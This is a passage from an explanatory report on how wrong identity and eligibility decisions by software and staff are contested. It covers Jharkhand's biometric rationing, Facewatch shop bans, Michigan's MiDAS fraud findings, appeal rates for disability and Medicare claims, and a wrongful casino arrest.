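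Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change between 2016 and 2018. They randomly assigned 132 sub-districts in 10 districts to either introduce the fingerprint requirement or serve as a comparison group, and surveyed 3,840 households, a sample representing 15.1 million beneficiaries. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the two groups is much better evidence of the requirement's effect than any data from the supermarkets.

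The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage. One likely reason is that a fingerprint shows that the customer came to the shop but not how much grain the dealer handed over. The requirement also reduced benefits by about 10% for households that had not linked their Aadhaar numbers.

The state then began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send, a step called reconciliation. Suppose a shop receives 100 sacks a month and its machine records sales of 80. The state concludes that 20 sacks must still be in the shop and sends only 80 the next month. If the dealer has already sold the 20 sacks illegally, customers entitled to 100 sacks have only 80 available to them. The state no longer replaces the stolen grain, so part of the loss falls on customers.

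Both leakage and the amount of grain that households received fell sharply after reconciliation began. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. That is between 10% and 13% of the population of 15.1 million, if they all belong to it. The harm seems to have come mainly from how officials managed the transition rather than from the technology itself, so a laboratory test of the fingerprint reader would have predicted very little of it.

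### The dispute over what the trial proved

The economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi had studied the same reform and accept the first result. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (2020), they note that they and the trial's researchers agree that compulsory fingerprint checks on their own brought "pain without gain".

Drèze and colleagues object that public summaries of the study gave the impression that the experiment had shown a fall in leakage, which it had not. The study randomly assigned the fingerprint requirement to sub-districts but did not randomize reconciliation. Its estimate of reconciliation's effect relies on comparing the periods before and after, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the fall. In a reply in the same series, Muralidharan and colleagues defend their methods and their interpretation of the results.

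The critics are right about the kind of evidence, and only the result for the fingerprint requirement should be called experimental. Still, smaller shipments leave less grain to steal, so it would be surprising if they had no effect on leakage. The dispute matters more for policy than for recourse, because neither side denies that legitimate recipients lost food.

### What a fallback is worth

In Jharkhand, a customer whose fingerprint check failed could in principle receive a one-time password by phone, and some shops with poor internet connections could serve people without checking a print. The researchers did not randomise access to these fallbacks, so the trial cannot isolate their benefit. Its results for households without a linked number show how much harm remained with these fallbacks in place.

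The value of a fallback depends on whether it works for the people who need it. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that fingerprints fail for 5% of customers and that 80% of all customers can receive a password. If phone access had nothing to do with fingerprints, the share turned away would be

5% × 20% = 1%.

But an elderly labourer with worn fingers is also less likely to have a working phone registered in their own name. If only 30% of the people whose fingerprints fail can receive the password, the share turned away is

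5% × 70% = 3.5%.

Of a million customers, 35,000 would then be refused instead of 10,000, and they would probably be the same people every month. An official who checks only whether most customers have phones would miss this.

An earlier reform in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh went much better. When the state introduced biometric smartcards for welfare payments, recipients with cards received more money and lost less to fraud, according to the International Growth Centre's *Biometric payment systems and welfare benefits*. In villages that switched, payments also became more punctual, equally for people with and without cards. Recipients without a card could therefore still collect money, which households without a linked number in Jharkhand could not count on.

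Fallbacks that let a dealer serve customers without a fingerprint can enable theft, because the dealer may be the person the system was meant to stop from stealing. A dealer who alone decides when the machine has failed can steal grain and record it as given to customers whose fingerprints did not match. A second person could approve each exception, or an official could phone a sample of the customers afterwards to ask whether they received their grain. Either check would do less harm than refusing everyone whose print does not match.

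India has since begun to use face recognition in some welfare schemes, including its nutrition programme for mothers and young children. This may work better for people with worn fingerprints, but it does not help a family whose identity number is missing from the file. Shops will also still need a way to serve a mother the camera does not recognise.

### The people missing from the records

The Jharkhand researchers visited households whether or not a machine had recorded a sale to them, so they could find people who had received nothing. A shop's own records would have shown these people only as customers who did not buy. The survey could still miss families who had never obtained a ration card.

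Supermarket records have larger gaps. They begin with an alert, so they leave out anyone a guard stopped on a hunch. A customer who leaves without objecting may never learn that software was involved. Scarlatti found no detectable change in sales at the trial stores, but losing a few dozen customers would not noticeably change sales across 25 supermarkets. The stores deleted matched images by midnight if staff had taken no action, so nobody can find out how many of the unconfirmed alerts were false.

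Interviewing shoppers as they leave would not fill these gaps, because wrongful approaches are too rare. If one visit in 100,000 led to a wrongful approach, a survey of 10,000 visits would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. An independent review of the pictures from every approach would be more practical, since the whole New Zealand trial produced fewer than 900 pairs. Without such a review, the public learns about wrongly stopped customers mostly from the few who complain, as some shoppers in Britain have.

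## Complaints from shoppers wrongly stopped in Britain

Facewatch, a British company, supplies face recognition to more than 125 retailers with thousands of shops, according to Biometric Update. Some people whom those shops wrongly turned away have described what they had to do to clear their names. Their accounts are good evidence of where complaints stall, but poor evidence of how often they do.

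### How a face gets on the list

A shop that subscribes to Facewatch can report anyone it reasonably suspects of a crime on its premises by uploading pictures, details of the incident and a witness statement. Facewatch reviews each report to check that it demonstrates an offence and gives reasonable grounds to suspect the person, according to its privacy notice as of 2025, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*. The suspect does not need to have been investigated or convicted, as the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) points out. Facewatch normally leaves out people under 18 and those aged 80 or over, unless they threaten someone's safety.

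Critics have accused Facewatch of listing people merely for bad behaviour. The company replied in 2022 that it accepted only documented crimes with a digitally signed statement. SmarterArticles reports that a legal complaint that year found that Facewatch's reporting categories included "urban explorer" and "other". Either way, the person who vouches for the allegation works for the shop that makes it, and nobody asks the suspect for their account.

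Facewatch decides which other shops receive alerts about a suspect. In 2022 the limit was 8 miles from the reporting shop in London and up to 46 miles in the countryside, according to Biometric Update. Those distances cover areas of about 200 and 6,600 square miles, so a single mistaken report can lead shops across a whole region to make the same error. Staff in the other shops receive pictures of the suspect, the type of offence, any warning about violence and a percentage showing how certain the match is. Facewatch shows the original report only to the shop that uploaded it, so guards elsewhere cannot check the accusation.

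A Facewatch entry lasts for up to 12 months after the last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either. The company removes an incident after an acquittal, a finding of no crime or the end of proceedings. This is little help to someone who was never reported to the police, because they have no charge to be acquitted of.

More allegations may reach the police in future. In October 2026 Facewatch began testing a service that sends case files to participating forces, which it would not name. It also plans to alert police within seconds when people in its most serious entries walk into a shop. An innocent person on the list might then face a police officer as well as a guard, but the officer could at least look into the allegation.

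Facewatch does not tell people that it has listed them, and often could not, because the shop may have a picture but no name. Signs at the entrance inform every customer that the system is running, but not whether they are on the list, so most listed people find out only when an employee approaches them.

### Warren Rajah is sent to the wrong company

Rajah was shopping in the Sainsbury's at Elephant and Castle in early 2026 when three employees approached him. One looked back and forth between a phone and his face, then nodded to the others. They took his shopping and told him to leave. When he asked why, they pointed to a notice in the window and told him to contact Facewatch, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software*.

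After he sent his passport and a photograph, Facewatch told him he was not in its database. Facewatch had a practical reason to ask for the photograph, since a list of faces is hard to search without one. But its answer could not resolve his complaint, because both companies said Sainsbury's employees had made the mistake.

Facewatch and the shop divide the legal responsibility. Facewatch is the data controller (the organisation legally responsible for how personal data is used) for the watchlist, and it advertises that its customers need not worry about deciding what to share. The shop is the controller for what it enters and for how it uses an alert. Rajah needed Sainsbury's to explain what its employees had done, but those employees had sent him to Facewatch. He eventually received an apology from Sainsbury's and a £75 voucher.

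Rajah's description suggests that one of the employees compared his face with a picture and confirmed the match, a task that people did badly in the laboratory. If so, the human check took place and failed, although the phrase "human error" may suggest that the employees simply walked up to the wrong person.

### Byron Long and the footage with three days left

B&M barred Long, 66, from its Cardiff store in April 2025. He was the person the shop had listed, so a passport would only have confirmed the match. He had to show instead that he had not stolen anything on his previous visit.

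Biometric Update reports that staff told Long the CCTV footage that cleared him had been due for deletion in three days. He says he could not have proved his innocence without it. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. He is no longer in the database. Big Brother Watch complained on his behalf to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

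Most people in Long's position would probably be too late. Facewatch itself says that most CCTV operators keep footage for 30 days, while an entry can last a year. If a wrongly accused person is equally likely to be stopped for the first time on any day of that year, the chance that the footage has already gone is

(365 − 30) / 365 ≈ 92%.

Regular customers are more likely to return before the footage is deleted. A shop could remove the problem by keeping footage of the whole visit for as long as the accusation stands. A short clip might not be enough, since it could show a customer picking something up and leave out the payment.

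TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* reports that staff at a Budgens accused a woman of stealing "loads of meat" the previous week, though she had not been in the shop for months. Footage of the person who did take the meat would have helped her.

### Ian Clayton's data request

In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains told Clayton, a retired health and safety professional from Chester, to put everything down and leave because the system had identified him as a shoplifter. He rang the number on the Facewatch poster. A recording told him that the company did not take calls and that he should send an email.

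Clayton made a subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about you, and learned that somebody had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident. SmarterArticles, which recounts the case, mentions an apology.

Asking Facewatch for a copy of their data is the most useful step available to a person with a wrong entry. Anyone can make a request, usually without paying, and the reply shows whether there is an entry and what it alleges. Facewatch requires proof of identity, which it says it deletes after checking it. An organisation normally has a month to reply, and until then the customer risks being turned away from every shop that receives alerts about them. The reply doesn't correct the entry, so the customer still has to ask Facewatch to change or erase it, and may have only their word against a signed witness statement.

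A request is much less useful after a false match, when the only relevant record is the alert. Facewatch's privacy notice gives the retention period for alerts as seven days in one passage and 48 hours in another, with an exception for data that the company expects to need in legal proceedings. Someone who takes two weeks to work out whom to ask may be told only that Facewatch holds nothing about them. Rajah was told much the same, so a shopper cannot tell from that answer whether the software or the staff made the mistake.

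### Matt Arnold and the suspended system

On 6 August 2026 Arnold had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a self-service checkout in the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich and was waiting for an employee to approve some alcohol. Two managers then told him that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* reports that a member of staff told him the AI had identified him. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* adds that staff directed him to Facewatch, as others had directed Rajah.

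Accounts differ on what went wrong. Big Brother Watch (2026) wrote that the shop had "wrongly flagged" an innocent man. The OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the accusation to the system misidentifying him. Facewatch told Asian Trader that its alert was correct and that the retailer had mishandled it. Sainsbury's also blamed human error.

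The companies' version is better supported than the other two, because the companies have access to the alert and neither of the other accounts offers any evidence about it. Arnold knew only what the staff had told him, and they may have misunderstood the alert. Sainsbury's was also admitting a fault in its own store. Still, it had a reason to protect a system that it was installing across the country, and nobody independent has published a comparison of the pictures. Staff error is the best available explanation, but it has not been established.

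Arnold did not have to prove anything, at least after he left the shop. Sainsbury's head office contacted him the next day to apologise, and the company suspended the system in the store. It says it does this whenever a customer complains, so that it can investigate and retrain staff if necessary.

A suspension protects other customers of the same store while it lasts, but not customers in the rest of the chain. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) reported that Sainsbury's already had the system in 55 stores and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas. In late November, Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reported that staff in Bromley had confused Monia Indge with someone the system had flagged and escorted her out. The resulting ban applied nationwide.

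### What "99.98% accurate" measures

After the East Dulwich incident, Sainsbury's assured customers that Facewatch was 99.98% accurate. The figure covers two algorithms and human review together. SmarterArticles notes that it comes from Facewatch's own judgement of its matches, not an independent audit. Facewatch has also published lower figures of 99.87% for live conditions and 99.97% for software and human analysts combined.

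Facewatch issued 516,739 alerts in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, according to The Grocer's *Facial recognition alerts to retailers more than double as shoplifting surges*. At that volume, even small differences between the figures matter. If each figure is the share of alerts that name the right person, the implied numbers of wrong alerts in 2025 are as follows.

| Claimed accuracy | Wrong alerts among 516,739 |
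|---|---|
| 99.87% | 672 |
| 99.97% | 155 |
| 99.98% | 103 |

Arnold instead read the figure as a share of all visits, so a rate of 0.02% would mean 200 errors in every million visits. He gave the rate as 0.2%, which is ten times too high. With millions of visits a week, the two readings give very different numbers of innocent people stopped.

On either reading, the figure leaves out most of what went wrong in these cases, because all four incidents could have happened even if the software never made a mistake. Rajah and Arnold were stopped after alerts that the companies consider correct. The software correctly identified Long as the person accused, but the accusation was false. The same apparently happened to Clayton.

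Facewatch's stronger argument is that people check the software's matches. It employs super-recognisers as analysts, and shop staff can dismiss an alert by pressing "no match". Its privacy notice is inconsistent about the analysts' checks. According to one passage, a trained Facewatch employee checks every alert. According to another, the company sends an alert if the similarity is at least 99% *or* an analyst considers it a match, so some alerts could go out without an analyst's review. Facewatch argues that customers' legal rights over automated decisions do not apply to its system because it has "meaningful human involvement". Yet the companies also blamed human involvement for the mistakes in the cases of Rajah, Long and Arnold.

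An outside auditor has certified that Facewatch manages its system in line with an international AI standard, SecurityBrief UK reports. The certificate covers matters such as risk management and human oversight, but does not measure how many innocent people shops stop.

The British Retail Consortium, a trade body, estimates that shops suffer almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 violent incidents against staff a year. The regulator repeats these figures in *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (ICO, 2026). Sainsbury's reported a 46% fall in theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour during its facial recognition trial, and said that 92% of the offenders it identified did not come back (Sledge, 2026, *Sainsbury’s rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply*). The trial began as eight weeks in two stores, where incidents could rise or fall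 a good deal by chance. The 92% may also include people who returned without the cameras recognising them. Even so, a large reduction in violence would benefit staff, and critics have to weigh that benefit against the uncounted harm to customers.

### What the regulator found

The ICO investigated Facewatch before any of these four incidents. In February 2022 it told the company that its use of personal data failed to balance its own and its customers' interests against the rights of the people it scanned and listed. The ICO's (2023) letter closing the case lists eight provisions that Facewatch had breached, covering fairness and transparency, the purposes for which it used data, how long it kept the data, its legal basis for using it, the special rules for biometric and criminal data, and the rights of children. One of the eight is a recital, which explains the law but does not itself impose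 a duty. The list does not include the duty to keep personal data accurate, which matters most to people like Long and Clayton.

The ICO nevertheless took no regulatory action, because Facewatch had made changes and promised more. Bonner (2023), then the deputy commissioner responsible, said that the company would focus on repeat offenders and significant offences, keep vulnerable people off the list and appoint a data protection officer. Outsiders cannot check most of the details because the ICO blacked out the information that Facewatch had supplied, as the company had asked, before releasing the letter under freedom of information law.

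Facewatch then advertised that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with data protection law. In May 2023 the ICO told the company that this claim was misleading and must stop. Facewatch apologised and removed it. Bonner's post now states that the decision was "not a blanket approval" of the company or of live face recognition.

In its closing letter, the ICO warned that it would revisit the matter if anyone reported further incidents. People have since reported several, but at the end of November 2026 SmarterArticles summed up the outcome as "Eight Breaches and No Enforcement". The ICO has mostly issued advice. In 2025 it told the media that retailers have a legitimate interest in using the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*. Its July 2026 guidance sets a "high bar", requiring shops to consider the alternatives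 and decide case by case whom to put on a watchlist.

The ICO may do little about an individual complaint. The Good Law Project, a campaign group that is challenging the ICO, says the regulator files complaints "for information purposes only" when it judges the harm to be low or moderate. According to the group, the ICO replies that sorting complaints counts as investigating them and that it may decide how to use its resources. The ICO could easily judge the harm from one embarrassing stop in a supermarket to be low or moderate, even if the same thing is happening to many other people.

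### A ban imposed by one guard

A guard who bans someone without using software is easier to argue with. The guard usually knows what the accusation is and may have seen the incident, so the customer can produce a receipt or ask to speak to the manager. The managers who dealt with Arnold were acting on an alert, and he complained that "people just listen to what the machine tells them to do". A guard can also refuse to listen, but the customer can still buy food at another shop.

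A ban imposed by a guard is often harder to trace. If it exists only in the guard's memory, a subject access request will not reveal it, it has no end date, and a new manager may not know about it. Clayton could at least obtain a document showing the mistake. Without records, complaints about guards are also less likely to reach a regulator or a newspaper, so the number of stories about Facewatch cannot show that its customers wrong more people than guards do.

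A shop can keep its own record without joining a network. The ICO's *Using personal information to protect your business from crime* gives the example of Ruth, a shopkeeper whose customer has attacked a cashier. Ruth writes down the date, the time and what happened. She also puts up a notice that only her staff can see, with one picture and a date for reviewing the ban, perhaps three months away. If she has barred the wrong person, that person can dispute the written accusation with her and shop elsewhere in the meantime.

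## Appeal and audit records for human and automated decisions

Benefit agencies and health insurers write to the people they refuse, so unlike most shops, they can count refusals, appeals and successful appeals. The counts don't come from experiments, and the schemes differ in what they decide as well as in whether software or staff decide it. The closest comparison comes from Michigan, where one agency reviewed both the fraud findings its software had made alone and those involving staff.

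### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system that looked for fraudulent benefit claims, among other tasks. Under state law, fraud meant that a claimant was overpaid because of an intentional misstatement or omission. MiDAS had no way to judge intent and instead applied fixed rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

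The software compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not say which weeks a person had worked, it spread the wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a cook earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other nine. The software assigns

$5,200 / 13 = $400

to every week, so the cook appears to have hidden nine weeks of wages.

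The agency's notice to Khadija Cole shows how the formula worked. The agency credited her with exactly $733.45 in wages every week from April to June 2014 and concluded that it had overpaid her $362 a week. Over 13 weeks that came to $4,706, and the agency added a penalty of four times as much, $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud during bankruptcy proceedings, so her case does not prove that the formula led the agency to accuse an innocent person.

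When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. Even if the claimant denied any intention to deceive, the rules treated three of the answers as fraud: that they had needed the money, that someone else had filed the claim, or that someone else had reported for them. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post, and the rules also treated a failure to reply as fraud.

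### Notices that people did not see

Many claimants never learned that they had a questionnaire to answer. MiDAS reviewed claims up to six years old, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming. Government Technology reports that some cases dated from 2007. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence received an email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. Paper letters went to the last address on file, and the agency kept using that address even after the post office returned a letter.

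One of these letters, addressed to Michelle Davison, came back in November 2014. In December she gave the agency a new address, a homeless shelter in Flint. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it found that she had committed fraud. Davison says she learned of this only when the tax authorities withheld her refund. She won a late appeal in 2017. Other claimants were partly responsible for missing their notices. Somebody opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails.

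The agency sent its finding in two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and often different case numbers. It explained the overpayment in one of them, but in neither did it explain why it thought the claimant had acted deliberately. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. They could appeal later with a good reason, but the notices did not include this information. After the deadline, the agency could take the money from their tax refunds and wages.

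### How many findings the agency reversed

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants sued. An early review found an error rate of 93% in the automated cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency then reviewed a larger set, all the fraud findings from the MiDAS period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

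| | Resolved by the computer | Flagged by the computer, then referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Appeals had settled only another 4,955 cases. Even if all those claimants had won, appeals would have corrected about one in ten of the findings that were eventually overturned. People who did appeal had good prospects, since judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% include cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, so not all of them cleared the claimant.

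### What the staff contributed

The table cannot establish that involving staff roughly halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. According to the court, reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to respond. If most of those findings were in the automated group, that group would have a higher reversal rate even if involving staff did not reduce errors.

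Some invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose that reviewers reverse 100% of the findings based on silence and 40% of all others, whoever made them. If silence accounts for 75% of the automated findings and 7% of those involving staff, the reversal rates are

automated: 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 40% = 85%

with staff: 0.07 × 100% + 0.93 × 40% ≈ 44%.

These match the real rates, although in this example the staff made no difference at all.

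The line between the groups is also unclear. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 findings with some staff involvement, but by August the figure was 22,589. In the lawsuit it estimated that only 14.8% of the findings might have been "auto-adjudicated" in the claimants' sense, whereas the table lists 64% as made by the computer. Each case passed through several stages, and either an employee or the software could complete most of them, so classifying a finding required deciding how much staff work was enough to call it human.

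The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases that later included staff involvement and contact with the claimant. The case files suggest that this involvement could be slight. The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes files in which an employee opened the case and the software then moved it from "pending adjudication" to closed within seconds. In Kristen Mendyk's file, this happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but the agency's witness attributed the finding against her to a human examiner.

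Employees who did decide cases used the same decision rules as the software. Davison's file has employees' names beside every step but one, and those employees still found fraud because she had not replied. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop on contesting government decisions, gives a simpler example. If a loan officer must refuse everyone whose credit score is 580 or lower, the score determines the refusal, even if a person signs the letter.

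The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in the group with staff involvement. Wage averaging was behind 72% of them, or about a third of all the findings reviewed in that group by then. These errors were correlated because employees and software had relied on the same faulty assumption. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. A person might have obtained such information before the finding by telephoning the claimant.

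The agency had wanted its staff to be stricter, and a consulting firm advised it to change a culture in which employees were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. The firm proposed that examiners review the software's recommendations rather than that the agency automate decisions fully. But an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing with it less work than correcting it.

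Michigan's records show that staff involvement was a poor safeguard in this system, since the agency reversed nearly half of the findings that involved staff. It is unclear from the records how well staff would have performed without MiDAS. In the year to September 2016, when staff again made all new fraud findings, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them, but that figure covers disputes of every kind and probably includes some left over from the MiDAS period.

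### Appeals against British disability decisions

The Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, provides a large, current record of decisions made by people. An official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides each claim, usually after a health professional has assessed the claimant. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the department to reconsider and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

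According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal. Some claimants did not appeal because they had already got the decision they wanted. In 19% of the appeals, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing.

Claimants won 63% of the PIP appeals that tribunals decided between July and September 2025, down five percentage points on the previous year, according to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*. If every appeal the department did not concede reached a hearing, and claimants won at that rate, about 70 of every 100 people who appealed would get a better decision.

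Yet tribunals overturned only 3% of all initial decisions. This figure is much lower than the 63% because so few decisions reach a hearing. Neither figure is the error rate. The 3% leaves out mistakes that claimants did not pursue and those the department conceded before a hearing. It is also a share of all decisions, including awards that claimants had no reason to dispute.

The department conceded 45% of appeals against its reviews of existing awards before they reached a hearing, and tribunals overturned only 1% of the decisions. A department that settled every strong case in advance could therefore look almost faultless in the tribunal's statistics.

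### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older and disabled people. Members need the insurer's advance approval, called prior authorisation, for many expensive treatments. Insurers use both software and staff to handle these requests, but the published figures do not separate refusals that began with software from those that began with a person.

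*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (KFF, 2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the decisions appealed. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while nobody appealed the other 3.6 million refusals.

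No one knows how many of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals were wrong. If people had appealed them all and won as often as those who did appeal, insurers would have overturned another 2.9 million. That estimate is probably too high, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But sick patients with strong cases may also lack the energy to appeal, or a doctor willing to do the paperwork.

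KFF has since published 2025 figures for the largest insurers, which refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed (*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026). These figures cover fewer insurers than the 2024 figures and exclude appeals over urgent requests, so they do not establish that appeals have become less successful. Insurers now have to publish these percentages but not the underlying counts, so readers cannot tell whether a rate is based on ten appeals or 100,000.

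### Why a high overturn rate is ambiguous

Insurers may overturn so many refusals because they refused too readily. KFF points out that the original request may also have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The refusal may then have been reasonable on the evidence available, although the patient still had to wait for treatment.

The overturn rate also depends on whether an outside body reviews the refusals that an insurer upholds. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews every refusal upheld on appeal. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has no automatic outside medical review when a private insurer manages the care, and there the large insurers overturned only 47% of the refusals appealed. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own refusals more carefully.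 A high overturn rate can therefore indicate that the appeal system works.

Overturn rates differ as much between insurers as between programmes. In Medicare Advantage in 2025, Centene overturned more than 90% of the refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. With differences this large, the gap between PIP's 63% and Medicare Advantage's 67% is not a safe basis for comparing people with software.

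Michigan's reviewers applied a stricter standard of proof than the original decision-makers had. After the federal labour department disallowed wage averaging, the agency reversed findings that relied on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of pay. Many employers did not, so some of the people the agency cleared may have been working while they claimed. The agency also said that in most of its reversals the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The fraud finding was still a serious error for someone facing a penalty of four times the overpayment.

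A low overturn rate is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the decisions are sound or that people cannot get the evidence they need to win their appeals.

### Idaho's undisclosed formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When the state cut some of these budgets, it refused to disclose the formula, which it called a trade secret. People could appeal, but they had no way to show what was wrong with the calculation. In the class action *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula. The claimants' experts then tested it and found serious statistical faults. In 2016 the court ruled that the formula was too unreliable to meet the constitutional standard of fairness.

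Before the disclosure, a record of few successful appeals in Idaho would have been weak evidence of the quality of the budgets. Each claimant could describe their own needs to a hearing officer, but the error was in a calculation applied to everyone. A single court order did more to address it than many separate appeals could have. Landau and colleagues warn that individual hearings may be a poor way to find errors in a shared calculation, and recommend that governments stop contractors from using trade secrecy to block a challenge.

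Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports another case from Idaho, in which a workshop participant with severe physical disabilities described how difficult it was to challenge the Medicaid agency's decisions after it adopted a new automated process.

### Two offices with the same success rate

The following example is invented. Two benefit offices each wrongly refuse 500 people, and every wrongly refused person who appeals wins. To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody else appeals. The number of errors that remain is

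wrong refusals × (1 − share who appeal × share of those who win).

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 500 | 500 |
| Share of them who appeal | 50% | 2% |
| Successful appeals | 250 | 10 |
| Success rate on appeal | 100% | 100% |
| Errors that remain | 250 | 490 |

Comparing only the success rates would make the offices look equally good at correcting their mistakes. Comparing the numbers of successful appeals would be even more misleading, because Office A would appear to make 25 times as many errors.

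Now suppose Office B brings in a more accurate decision-maker, human or automated, and cuts its wrong refusals from 500 to 300. If 2% still appeal, 294 errors remain, which is more than Office A leaves with its less accurate decisions. Office B would have to reduce its wrong refusals to about 255 to match Office A. It could get the same result with its original decision-maker by raising the appeal rate to 50%.

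Whether people appeal depends partly on their knowing about the decision and having time to respond. Michigan's claimants often missed the deadline because they had not seen the notice. Cost also affects whether people appeal. Deb Fragel, who helped claimants in Michigan, told FOX 17 that people took time off work and advocates travelled to hearings, only for the judge to dismiss the case. Landau and colleagues say that few people on low incomes can pay a lawyer and that free legal services are overstretched. In Britain, the number of people waiting for a PIP appeal has almost quadrupled in four years, and a claimant who needs the money now may accept a poor decision instead of joining the queue. For a wrongly refused person, clear notice, a realistic deadline and an affordable appeal can matter as much as whether an official or a computer made the decision.

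## Court rulings and settlements on who must answer

Unlike a benefit claimant, someone whom a casino or police force misidentifies usually has no tribunal that can reverse the decision. By the time they find a lawyer, everyone may already agree that there was a mistake, and the lawsuit is then about who should pay for it. Judges can make people testify under oath and hand over records, so these cases contain better evidence about responsibility than a shopper's complaint does, but they are a poor guide to how often mistakes happen. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* refers to more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years, but nobody can count the people who never learned that software had picked them out.

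### Jason Killinger and the "100% match"

On 17 September 2023, Jason Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, visited the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, during a break. The casino's face recognition system matched him to a man it had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Staff called the police and reported a positive identification, according to the *Complaint* that Killinger's lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper, filed against the arresting officer in July 2025.

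Killinger had a valid driving licence that listed a different height, eye colour and date of birth from the barred man's, but Officer Richard Jager arrested him. Police held Killinger for about 11 hours, until his fingerprints proved who he was.

Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes Jager's body camera video of part of the encounter. In it, the officer admits that Killinger could have a doppelgänger, but says that the software showed "a 100% match" and that a reasonable person would see one man with "two different IDs with two different names". A licence should clear up mistaken identity, but Jager took it as a sign of fraud. He also gave the 100% figure too much weight. The National Academies warn that a similarity score is not a percentage match. It is also unclear what the casino's software displayed.

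Jager has since testified in a deposition (questioning under oath before a trial) that the Reno police accepted face recognition as a matter of custom and policy, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Jager explained the licence by saying he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues licences.

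Other parts of Killinger's account are still only allegations. He says that he also offered a pay stub and a vehicle registration in his name, that hours in handcuffs hurt his shoulder, and that Jager fabricated evidence. He has asked for a jury trial.

### The casino, the officer, the city and the supplier

The casino settled first, in a separate lawsuit and on undisclosed terms, which removed it from the broader case, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. The casino had the most control over the match, since it ran the system, had barred the other man and called the police. Because it settled, there was no public finding on whether it had been careless.

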